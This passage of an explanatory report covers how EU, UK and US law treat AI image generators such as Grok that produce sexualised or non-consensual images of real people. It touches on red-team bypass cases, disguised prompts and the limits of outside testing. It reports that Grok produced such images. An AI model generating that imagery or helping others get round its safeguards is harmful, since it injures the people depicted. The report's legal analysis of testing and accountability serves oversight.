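The ban also covers only certain types of picture. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are non-consensual, realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people and child sexual abuse material. The sexualised pictures of real people in Mindgard's first ChatGPT case come close to what the ban is meant to prevent. The violent scenes of invented adults in the second case would mostly fall outside it, even if a user could produce them easily.

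Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a prohibition on realistic material that shows, among other things, an identifiable person's intimate parts. Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so regulators could disagree about whether the prohibition would cover the swimwear pictures Grok produced in January.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people and organisations can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which gives companies a strong reason to want the guidelines to specify what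 kind of testing is enough.

In Britain, the lawyer James Broomhall told Reuters that a company like xAI could face large fines under the Online Safety Act of 2023 if it had not properly policed its tools. He added that the company might be criminally liable if someone proved it had deliberately set up its chatbot to create such images. On this account, a successful bypass would be evidence about the company's precautions, but would not be enough to show whether it had properly policed its tools. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed X's new curbs but continued its investigation.

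American officials focused first on stopping the pictures. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, while 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it planned to prevent Grok from producing non-consensual pictures of people in revealing clothing or suggestive poses. Their request covers both plain and disguised prompts. In July, Axios mentioned a pending lawsuit alleging that Grok created deepfake child sexual abuse material. As Axios describes it, the suit concerns the pictures, not a false claim about safety.

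Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against xAI for unfair or deceptive practices, though he thought state action more likely. A deception case would probably depend on what the company had led people to believe. A claim to have fixed a particular bypass would be easier to disprove than a general claim to have safeguards, particularly if the company's own records showed that staff knew about variations that still worked.

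The strongest evidence against X's January promise would be a picture from the Grok account itself. If a plain request had produced it, the company could not blame deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards.

Outside testers cannot check every legal duty in this way. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains that American law on illegal imagery has no exception for research or testing. A tester who got a system to produce child sexual abuse material could therefore be committing a crime. The EU ban may leave more room for authorised tests, since Orrick says that the part on child abuse material allows a "without right" defence under national law, but this will vary by country. Where the law allows no such tests, companies may have to rely on substitutes, such as checking separately whether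 a system will draw sexual content and whether it recognises children.
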